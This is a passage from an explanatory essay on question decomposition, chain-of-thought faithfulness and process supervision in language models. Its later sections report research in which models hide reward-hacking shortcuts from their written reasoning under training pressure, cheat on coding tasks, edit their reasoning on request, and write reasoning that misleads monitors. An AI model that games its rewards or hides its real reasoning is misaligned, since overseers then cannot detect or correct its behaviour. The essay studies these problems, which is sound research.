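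Developers increasingly use models to find such errors too. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this on 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of which contain false claims. As the source text grew from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 76% to 67%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 79% to 83%. The researchers also tried decomposing the check by matching each small piece of a summary with the most relevant part of the novel and accepting the summary only if every piece passed. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 83% but cut the older DeepSeek-V3's from 68% to 51%, barely better than guessing. This is probably because a weaker judge makes more mistakes when it has more separate judgements to make, and a single wrong rejection fails a good summary.

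## Question decomposition in language processing and its debt to factored cognition

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their method for summarizing books came from iterated amplification. By then, researchers in language processing had for years been teaching computers to split up questions in ways that look much like factored cognition. Most of this work grew out of database queries and reading-comprehension tests rather than factored cognition, and some of it appeared before the 2018 paper on amplification. The clearest exception is *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), which cites that paper. Perez later described the system as a form of amplification.

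### Questions as database queries

A semantic parser translates an ordinary question into a formal query that a program can run on a database. Such systems date back to at least the early 1970s. A formal query consists of smaller operations, so the translation also splits the question into parts. But these systems can only answer questions about facts stored in the database.

Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, kept the splitting but replaced the database with a search engine. Their example asks which city is the birthplace of the author of *Without End* and also hosted Euro 2012, a football championship. It takes four steps:

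1. Find the author of *Without End*. The search returns two candidates, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski.
2. Find each candidate's birthplace, which gives Cardiff and Lviv.
3. Find the cities that hosted Euro 2012, which include Warsaw, Kiev and Lviv.
4. Keep the cities that appear in both lists. Only Lviv does.

Follett is a mistake, since his novel is called *World Without End*, but the last step removes him because Cardiff hosted no matches.

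Talmor and Berant's system was simpler than this example. It could split a question only once, either by inserting the answer to one part into the other or by keeping what the two answers had in common. It also tried answering each question whole and kept the answer with the higher confidence score. They tested it on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of 34,689 questions they made by automatically extending simple database queries and paying people to rewrite the results in natural English. The system's top answer was correct for 27.5% of the test questions, compared with 20.8% without splitting. On a sample of the questions, people who could use Google for up to four minutes per question reached 63%.

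### What a subquestion leaves out

In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) worked with HotpotQA, a collection of "multi-hop" questions, which usually require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Their system, DecompRC, makes subquestions by cutting phrases out of the original question, and learned where to cut from only 400 labelled examples. It tries several ways of splitting each question, and another model chooses among the resulting answers.

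The usual score on HotpotQA is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, up to 100. DecompRC scored 70.6, and a similar model that read the whole question at once scored 67.1. The difference was much larger when the researchers reversed comparisons, for example by changing "born earlier" to "born later", and counted the lower score in each original and reversed pair. DecompRC then scored 55.8 and the other model 19.3. The other model had apparently often relied on the wording instead of comparing dates.

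Min and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small trial of factored cognition, though they did not use the term. They had people answer the subquestions of 50 multi-hop questions without seeing the originals. The answers scored 72.7. Of the 15 failures, seven came from how the questions were split, and most of the others from faulty reference answers, partial matches and human mistakes. One original question asked which animal races every year for a national title as part of a college football bowl game. The first subquestion asked only which bowl game, and several games fit because the detail about the animal was in the other subquestion. Min and colleagues suggested showing the original question alongside the subquestions. That would fix the problem, but people would no longer work with the narrow context that Ought wanted.

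### A worked question in Break's notation

*Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard notation for splitting questions. Its dataset, Break, contains 83,978 decompositions of questions about databases, images and texts. Each decomposition is a numbered list of steps, in which a symbol such as #1 stands for the result of step 1. The table shows the steps for finding which authors have more than 500 papers, with invented results.

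| Step | Instruction | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return authors | Select a set of things | Ada, Ben and Chen |
| 2 | Return papers of #1 | Look up something related to them | Each author's papers |
| 3 | Return the number of #2 for each of #1 | Count within groups | Ada 620, Ben 480, Chen 510 |
| 4 | Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 | Compare with a number | Ada and Chen |

The notation has 13 operations, modelled mainly on SQL, a language for querying databases. Wolfson and colleagues trained 64 paid workers to write the decompositions, and experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 to be correct. The workers saw only the question, so they wrote the whole plan before anyone had answered any of the steps, whereas in iterated amplification H chooses each subquestion after seeing the earlier answers. This difference hardly matters for counting papers, but in the transit example,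 learning that one design needs a tunnel under a river would change what the planner should ask next.

Wolfson and colleagues used these plans to search Wikipedia for the paragraphs that HotpotQA questions require. F1 rose from 43.3 to 52.4 with plans written by people, and to 49.3 with plans written by a model. Break includes no reference answers for the intermediate steps, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out, so researchers who use it can check only the final answer.

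The papers that introduced ComplexWebQuestions, DecompRC and Break do not cite Christiano or any other alignment research. The authors may still have known about amplification, but they name semantic parsing as a source, which is enough to explain what they built.

### Perez's route from amplification

Perez and colleagues wanted a model to learn to split HotpotQA questions without any human examples. They collected about 10 million simple questions, nearly all from the web. For each hard question q, they then looked for the two simple questions s₁ and s₂ with the highest value of

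f(q, s₁) + f(q, s₂) − f(s₁, s₂)

where f measures how similar two questions are. Both simple questions should therefore resemble q but not each other.

The pairs this search found were often about the wrong people or places, so the researchers did not want the model to copy them. Instead, they borrowed a machine translation technique that learns from texts in two languages even when no sentence in one matches a sentence in the other. They treated hard questions as one language and pairs of simple questions as the other, and trained the model to translate in both directions and recover the text it had started from.

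A second model answered the subquestions, and a third used those answers, along with the original question and paragraphs, to produce the final answer. When asked whether Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier are from the same country, the first model generated subquestions about where "Coldplay and Coldplay" are from and what country Bouvier is from. Despite the garbled wording, the system identified Coldplay as British and Bouvier as Canadian, and correctly answered no.

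Splitting questions into subquestions raised F1 from 77.0 to 80.1 on the standard test, and by 10 and 11 points on two versions with different misleading paragraphs. To find out why, the researchers trained the final model with only parts of the added information. Subquestions without answers did not help, and the sentences containing the answers helped just as much without the subquestions. Splitting therefore helped mostly by finding relevant text, as it later did in Ought's work on scientific papers.

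Perez and colleagues cite Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's paper on amplification for the idea of using good performance on simple questions to answer harder ones. They thank Christiano for feedback, as well as Jonathan Berant, who worked on ComplexWebQuestions and Break, and Sewon Min, first author of DecompRC. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, partly funded Perez through a fellowship.

In 2021, Perez explained his motives to the podcast host Jeremie Harris in *Making AI Safe through Debate*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had got him interested in the long-term effects of AI, and he had imagined sending a thousand copies of himself to read different parts of the internet and report back. He later looked for training methods that could go beyond human ability instead of imitating it, and found few that seemed plausible besides amplification and debate. He presented his work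 on Wikipedia questions as an example of the amplification step. He said this a year after the paper, but the citation and the thanks to Christiano support his account.

However, the system took little from the original proposal beyond that step. HotpotQA has an answer key, which Perez and colleagues used to train the final model. They did not train a model to give the combined answers without the subquestions, or repeat the process with a better model. They also removed people from the task of splitting questions, where Christiano and colleagues expected the learner to pick up human goals. Wu and colleagues later wrote that Perez's group had used "similar ideas" with a single step of decomposition. They were describing a similar technique, and did not credit the system with any of amplification's safety aims.

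### Prompts that do the splitting

By 2021 Perez was prompting GPT-3 with a few examples to write subquestions, and he told Harris that these worked better than the ones from his specially trained models. Several groups published similar prompting methods in 2022.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) have a model list easier subproblems and then solve them in order. Each new prompt includes the earlier subproblems and their answers, and the original problem comes last. One task is to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", the model first finds "ke" for the first two words and then adds the "g" from "learning".

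The prompts contained lists of only two or three words. On lists of 12 words, a version of GPT-3 got 74% right with least-to-most prompting and 32% with chain of thought, in which it worked through each list from the beginning. Most of the remaining errors came from dropping or adding a letter when joining the results.

The difference was largest on SCAN, a test that asks for the actions described by commands such as "look thrice after jump". When the test commands required longer action sequences than the examples, least-to-most prompting reached 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%. The model needed no additional training, but Zhou and colleagues had written eight examples of how to split commands and 14 of how to translate them. They chose the 14 translation examples to cover everything a command could mean. The person who writes such examples has a role similar to the hand-written program's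 in the 2018 amplification experiments.

Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most prompting" from educational psychology, where it refers to a series of prompts that help a student learn a skill. They present the method as a way to improve on chain-of-thought prompting, which does poorly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt.

Three other methods from 2022 differ mainly in when they split the question and what answers the parts. In self-ask, by Ofir Press and colleagues, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and decides whether it needs another. Successive prompting also chooses each question based on the previous answers, so both methods are closer to H's procedure than a plan written in advance is. In decomposed prompting, one prompt assigns the steps to other prompts, trained models or ordinary programs that specialize in them.

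Press and colleagues also measured how often a model gets the parts of an answer right but fails to combine them, which they called the compositionality gap. Suppose x is a book, f(x) its author and g(f(x)) the year the author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model gets both x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) right but gets x → g(f(x)) wrong. Splitting the question should be able to fix these cases, since the model can already take each step, but it can't help in the same way if the model can't name the book's author.

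### Whether stronger models still benefit

Press and colleagues found the gap in GPT-3 models, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms it in newer ones, mostly from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Each prompt in the newer tests contained example pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model had to give the next output directly. The results therefore show that newer models can still fail to combine facts they know when they answer directly, but not how much a separate splitting procedure adds for a model that already writes out its reasoning.

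Perez expected splitting questions to help more as models improved, because better models write better subquestions. His 2020 results were consistent with this, as splitting added 1.2 points of F1 with the weakest version of the final model, 2.6 with a stronger one and 3.1 with the strongest. The more recent *LongNovel* test partly supports his expectation, since splitting helped the newer model and hurt the older one.

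Harris suggested to Perez that a sufficiently advanced model might split questions internally. Perez agreed that this could happen for the kinds of questions people commonly answer online, which may need only two to four subquestions. He thought an explicit procedure would still be useful for questions that need far more splitting than any in the training data. The SCAN result fits that view, although SCAN's commands follow a small set of fixed rules.

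More steps also create more chances for error. Perez noted that if a model gives George Washington's birth year as 1900, it will wrongly conclude that Abraham Lincoln was born first. He suggested splitting a question in several ways, also asking it directly, and giving less weight to answers the model has little confidence in. Talmor and Berant's system had already used confidence to choose between a split question and a whole one.

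### Common ancestors and gaps in the record

Similar methods are weak evidence of influence, because people divided up problems long before either field existed. To find out when Barack Obama's wife was born, the system in *KBQA* (2019) first finds his wife and then her birth year. The paper calls this divide and conquer, a standard name for solving a problem by splitting it into smaller ones. Wu and colleagues trace task decomposition to work by Singh in 1992 and by Dayan and Hinton in 1993. Dayan and Hinton's system had high-level learners set tasks for lower-level ones. Amplification and academic question answering therefore share some older sources.

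OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that several recent algorithms also split up problems while solving them, but said amplification differed because it starts without a training signal. By that standard, the question-answering systems from ComplexWebQuestions to least-to-most prompting differ from amplification, because their developers had correct answers to work with.

The dates also suggest that the earliest work arose independently. Talmor and Berant published in March 2018, two months before Ought's presentation on factored cognition and seven months before the amplification paper. Christiano's essays had been public since 2016, so they could have influenced Talmor and Berant, but nothing in their paper suggests that they did.

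Factored cognition research also borrowed from language processing. In 2019, Ought used GPT-2 with a question about Ernest Rutherford's schools that Talmor and Berant also use to illustrate ComplexWebQuestions, so Ought had almost certainly drawn on their dataset. Safety researchers later returned to question decomposition for another purpose. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* uses it to make a model's written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

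The origins of the 2022 prompting methods are harder to establish. Zhou and colleagues do not mention amplification in their paper on least-to-most prompting, but they could have picked up some of its ideas from Perez's paper, which was well known by then. Self-ask and successive prompting are linked to the academic work through Sewon Min, who co-wrote the first, and Matt Gardner, a co-author of Break, who co-wrote the second. Decomposed prompting came largely from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of Break's authors also worked. These links make academic question answering the more likely source, but Min had also given Perez feedback on a paper that cited amplification, so the two lines of research were no longer fully separate by 2022.

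## Chain of thought compared with a tree of separate questions

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting to improve on chain of thought, a simpler method from earlier in 2022 in which a language model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. Chain of thought can resemble factored cognition because it turns a hard problem into a series of easy steps. The difference is that a single run of the model writes every step with access to all the earlier ones, whereas HCH assigns each part to a separate copy that is given little else. This affects how much a reader can learn from the steps about where the answer came from.

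### Origins in games and arithmetic

Some of GPT-3's first users found the technique by playing with the model. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography of the subject, lists 2020 threads on the message board 4chan in which people had GPT-3 do arithmetic in the role of a fictional character. In July 2020 a user, kleptid, posted about teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another. Another user, blixt, had it add an internal monologue in parentheses.

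Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad. They argued that this should help because a Transformer does a fixed amount of computation before it writes each token, so a model that has to answer at once cannot spend longer on a harder problem. A model that writes intermediate results first can continue for as long as it needs and read back what it has written. To add 29 and 57, a model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, the larger models with a scratchpad could also add some numbers of nine or ten digits, while models without one failed completely. On polynomials, a large model given four worked examples got 20% of new problems right with a scratchpad and 9% without.

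Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, named the method and used it without any extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the written reasoning is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples contained only answers, but when they included the reasoning, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got 9.

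On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Small models gained nothing and often wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or give the reasoning only after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as answering directly. Extra computation or a reminder of relevant facts therefore could not explain the benefit, which came from working through the steps in words.

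Neither Nye and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues give amplification as a motive. Nye and colleagues wanted to get around a limit of the Transformer. Wei and colleagues say their method draws on GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples and on earlier research on training models to write out solutions. Some of that research dates from 2017, before the paper on amplification. EleutherAI did connect written steps with factored cognition when it had GPT-3 simplify nested sums, but chain of thought seems to have arisen without help from alignment research.

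### One question solved both ways

Factored cognition did influence a later attempt to improve on chain of thought. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared chain of thought with factored decomposition, a method closer to HCH. The paper cites both the 2018 paper on amplification and Ought's work. Ethan Perez, who had split up Wikipedia questions in 2020, set the direction of the project.

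One of their examples is the question of whether Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With chain of thought, the model writes a single passage. It states that Scooby-Doo is about the size of a Great Dane, assumes a weight of 150 pounds, compares the pouch to a small pillowcase, and concludes that he would not fit.

Factored decomposition handles the question in separate calls to the same model:

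1. **Splitting:** one call reads the question and lists what it needs to know, which is what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big that kind of animal is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.
2. **Answering:** a new call identifies Scooby-Doo as a Great Dane. Another, which receives only the question about the pouch, answers that it is about 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide.
3. **Updating:** the model puts "Great Dane" into the remaining subquestion, and a new call answers that these dogs stand 32 to 36 inches tall.
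4. **Combining:** a final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and concludes that he would not fit.

Now suppose the user adds that they think the answer is yes. With chain of thought, this remark is in the model's context at every step. The model might assume a puppy or an unusually stretchy pouch to reach the answer the user expects, without mentioning the user's opinion. With a tree of separate questions, the call that estimates the size of the pouch never receives the remark, so the remark cannot affect its estimate. However, the calls that choose the subquestions and draw the conclusion do receive it, so it can still bias them.

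### How much the steps have to matter

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model can be unfaithful by writing something that played no part in its reasoning or by leaving out something that did. The written steps can be correct in either case. Wei and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 right answers and found it sound in 48, but that reasoning may still have played no part in how the model reached its answers.

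In HCH, a person who asks a copy how big the pouch is receives only the copy's reply, so unless they already knew the size, their answer has to depend on that reply. A model using chain of thought has the original question in its context throughout, so it can settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to that answer but had no effect on it.

Nye and colleagues' account of scratchpads suggests that a model has to rely on its written steps when a problem, such as a long addition, takes more computation than it can do at once. It can probably answer the question about Scooby-Doo without writing anything. The same applies to the last call in factored decomposition, where the model could ignore the answers it receives because it has already learned that Great Danes are large.

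Each step in a chain of thought can depend on the results of earlier steps, as in the 2018 algorithm but not in a plan written in advance. If a model alternates between asking itself questions and answering them, the text looks like one of H's transcripts. But H's transcripts record an exchange between a person and separate copies of X, whereas a single copy of the model writes the whole chain of thought and can make the questions fit the answers. Separate copies are not fully independent either, because they have had the same training and, as Armstrong pointed out, may share a bias even when none of them sees another's work.

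### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes subquestions and answers in one continuous text. Comparing all three methods separates the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of isolating them. The researchers used an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four standard sets. Each method's prompt contained the same 14 example questions, with good reasoning written in that method's format.

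They measured faithfulness in three ways, adapting tests by Tamera Lanham, Miles Turpin and their colleagues:

- **Cutting:** they cut off the reasoning after each step and asked for an answer. If the model reaches its final answer after the first step or two, it probably did not need the rest.
- **Adding a mistake:** a model inserted an error into one step, and the model under test continued from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its reasoning.
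- **Misleading cues:** they had the user suggest a wrong answer, or arranged the examples so that the right choice was always A. The model essentially never mentioned these cues in its reasoning, so a fall in accuracy means that something unstated influenced the answer.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they reworded the reasoning, which should not change the answer if only its meaning matters. In the other, they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler.

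In the table, more faithful reasoning should give higher numbers in the second and third rows and lower numbers in the last two.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
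| Accuracy lost when the examples' answer is always A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (2.1-point gain) |

Writing subquestions accounts for most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes, even when the model writes them all in one text. Answering each subquestion in isolation accounts for nearly all of the increased sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short. Isolation also accounts for the resistance to the user's suggestion, since without it the model followed the suggestion more often when it wrote subquestions than when it used ordinary chain of thought. The cue in the examples had little effect on any of the methods, and the researchers attribute the small gain to noise.

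These tests measure faithfulness only indirectly. If a model spots an added mistake and corrects it in the next step, its answer will stay the same, and the test will wrongly treat this as a sign that the model ignored its stated reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the model's actual reasoning to check their measures against, and that they tested one model on four kinds of question. Still, factored decomposition did best on every measure of faithfulness, even though the tests have different weaknesses.

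### The price of isolation

Without any written reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly. Chain of thought added 6.3 points, and factored decomposition added only 2.1. On HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions usually take several steps, factored decomposition added 6 and 4 points, but on elementary science questions it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Some of the loss comes from subquestions that make no sense on their own. The model sometimes left out necessary context, got no useful reply, and asked again without fixing the problem. People had the same difficulty in Min and colleagues' trial, where a subquestion about a football game omitted the animal that identified the game. At other times the answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why. A model that writes everything in one context can avoid the missing-context problem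 because it always has the whole question.

The order reversed, however, when the user suggested a wrong answer. Factored decomposition got 72.6% right, ordinary chain of thought 64.7%, and chain-of-thought decomposition 56.5%. Isolating the subquestions lowered accuracy on neutral questions but preserved it when the prompt was misleading. Christiano's proposal is also meant for cases where something misleading may influence an answer and a person cannot tell which influences are harmful.

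### Comparison with the five conditions

Factored decomposition clearly meets only the third of the five conditions, since calls to the same model answer the subquestions. It meets the second at most partly, because people influence how the model splits a question through the examples in the prompt but do not choose the subquestions or combine the answers. The questions had an answer key. Nobody trained the model to give the combined answers directly or repeated the process with an improved model.

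Ordinary chain of thought also fails the third condition, because there are no separate copies. In Wei and colleagues' version, people wrote eight examples but did not retrain the model. Developers later began training models on the results of longer reasoning, which could create a loop like Christiano's, but without isolated copies.

### Whether newer models state what drove their answers

Newer "reasoning models" are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers hope to catch unwanted behaviour by reading these chains, but *Position* (2026) cautions that they are still not guaranteed to be faithful. It describes a test that changes a factor the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes too. If a model gives Scooby-Doo's size as its reason for answering no, replacing him with a mouse should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, his size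 was not the real reason.

Some evidence suggests that faithfulness has improved. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But that study tested only one kind of influence, hints about which answer the user favoured, on one set of exam questions. *Lie to Me* also describes research that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily a reader can detect what matters from the reasoning. A chain of thought can appear faithful and still omit a key factor, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

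Some models can also adjust what they write in their reasoning when told to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. The better a model is at this, the less a reader can assume that its reasoning is an unedited record.

### Training that reaches the reasoning

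Written reasoning can also become less informative during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

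Meanwhile, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start of training became about 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model apparently still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or less obvious words. Someone who only counted those words would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

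In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so its exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood argues that this may make the reasoning misleading, so that developers overlook cheating or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. The next model could have the same problem if a company starts its training with the earlier model's reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when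 it assessed their risks.

Training choices may also affect whether a model's reasoning is faithful even when they aren't meant to control what the reasoning contains. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The run with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model produced reasoning that did not match the model's output, while the run without the penalty produced faithful reasoning. With only two runs, the difference could have other causes.

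Judging only the final output may not protect the reasoning either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) reports that, in toy tasks, models penalized for admitting in their output that they had cheated also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. The same model writes both texts, so training that changes one can change the other. Isolated contexts would not necessarily prevent this. Each copy is kept from reading the original question, but all copies share the same weights, so a habit learned at one node can appear at all the others.

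## Process supervision and its three meanings

Process supervision means training on a model's steps, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Researchers have used "process supervision" for three practices: building a system out of steps that people understand, rewarding each correct step of a solution, and training a model without crediting a step for its later consequences. These practices prevent different failures, and a developer can adopt any one without the others.

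A move in the game of Go helps to tell them apart. In 2016 AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who saw how good it was only after the game (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Outcome supervision rewards the move because AlphaGo won. A person grading each move during the game would probably have marked it as a mistake.

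### Building a system from steps people understand

Ought gave "process supervision" its broadest meaning in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun. People directly supervise each part of a process-based system, which is what Ought wanted Elicit to be, whereas training adjusts all the parts of an outcome-based system together to improve the final result. The James Webb Space Telescope illustrates confidence based on process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

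The essay contains no formula, but its training signal for part t amounts to

rₜ = J(xₜ, yₜ)

where xₜ is what the part receives, yₜ is what it produces, and J is a person's judgement of how well it did its own job. The final result does not appear. In a system that answers questions, one model could learn from people to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages, and another to summarize them. If the first model instead learned whichever queries led to highly rated answers, the system would move towards the outcome-based end.

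This signal gives no part a reason to distort its work to raise a final score. It can also train systems for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasts decades ahead. However, a part can still exploit flaws in how its own work is judged, and a system of well-understood parts may do something nobody wants, as in the example of the transport office full of clerks. A Go program built this way would play Move 37 only if one of its parts could give a reason that people accepted.

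Ought expected developers to feel constant pressure to abandon process-based systems, because training all the parts together almost always improves performance on any single measure. As the parts adapt to one another, they lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and later replaced them. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might reject changes that made its parts harder to understand, but a commenter asked why the people running it would include such a rule when they faced the same pressure.

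### Rewarding each step for correctness

A chain of thought has no separate parts to supervise, but people can still mark its steps. A process reward model learns from these marks to estimate whether a step is correct, while an outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was correct. For a problem x and a solution with steps s₁ to sₜ so far, the process reward is

rₜ = P(step t is correct | x, s₁, ..., sₜ)

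Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A solution with five steps at 95% each scores 0.77, but if one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the logarithm of each probability as the reward, so that adding the rewards has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. They trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Wei and colleagues had also used. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems a model got wrong, and reasoning error, the share of its correctly answered problems where the solution contained a wrong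 step. People checked for wrong steps on 200 problems per model.

In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. A model rewarded only for final answers got the correct answer, 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which did not lower its reward.

In the table, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

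| Training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
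| Reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising the steps barely changed how often the models got the right answer, but greatly reduced how often they got there by bad reasoning. The model in the sixth row also reasoned fairly well, even though it learned from an outcome reward model. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. This result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Small differences in reasoning error mean little because the human checkers often disagreed. The 19.8%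 reasoning error in the first row would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

To train the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A step was a major mistake if it contained false information or if reaching the right answer required undoing it. Every step after it also counted as wrong. So if a reviewer did not see where an unusual step was leading and marked it as a mistake, the rest of a correct solution would count as wrong.

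### Eight hundred thousand step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People assigned about 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They usually stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because each of these contained a mistake the model had missed.

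A model based on GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model chose the one it scored highest, which was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did worse, only slightly beating majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

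The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so comparing them was not a fair test of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model, instead of people, to label identical sets of solutions for smaller reward models. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every training set size, from one solution per problem to 200. Lightman and colleagues think that Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because they had few step labels, since a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels.

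Rewarding correct steps discourages lucky answers and helps locate mistakes, but the reward applies only to what the model writes, which may not reflect its actual reasoning. The model can also learn to write steps that merely look correct to the reward model. If training adds up the rewards for all steps, an early step can earn credit by making later steps easier to score well on.

### Withholding credit for later consequences

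Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step t for the sake of the total

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. In MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the total with

rₜ = immediate rewardₜ + approvalₜ

and train each step only on its own rₜ. Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without observing what follows. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

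AlphaGo would therefore have had great difficulty learning Move 37, because its later victory could not have raised the move's reward. The same rule removes the incentive for a harmful step that pays off in a way nobody anticipated. Uesato and colleagues had already argued, similarly, that if people rate each action separately, a system gains nothing from an action that makes users easier to please later. When they trained on the scores of their process reward model, they also treated each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there.

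Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

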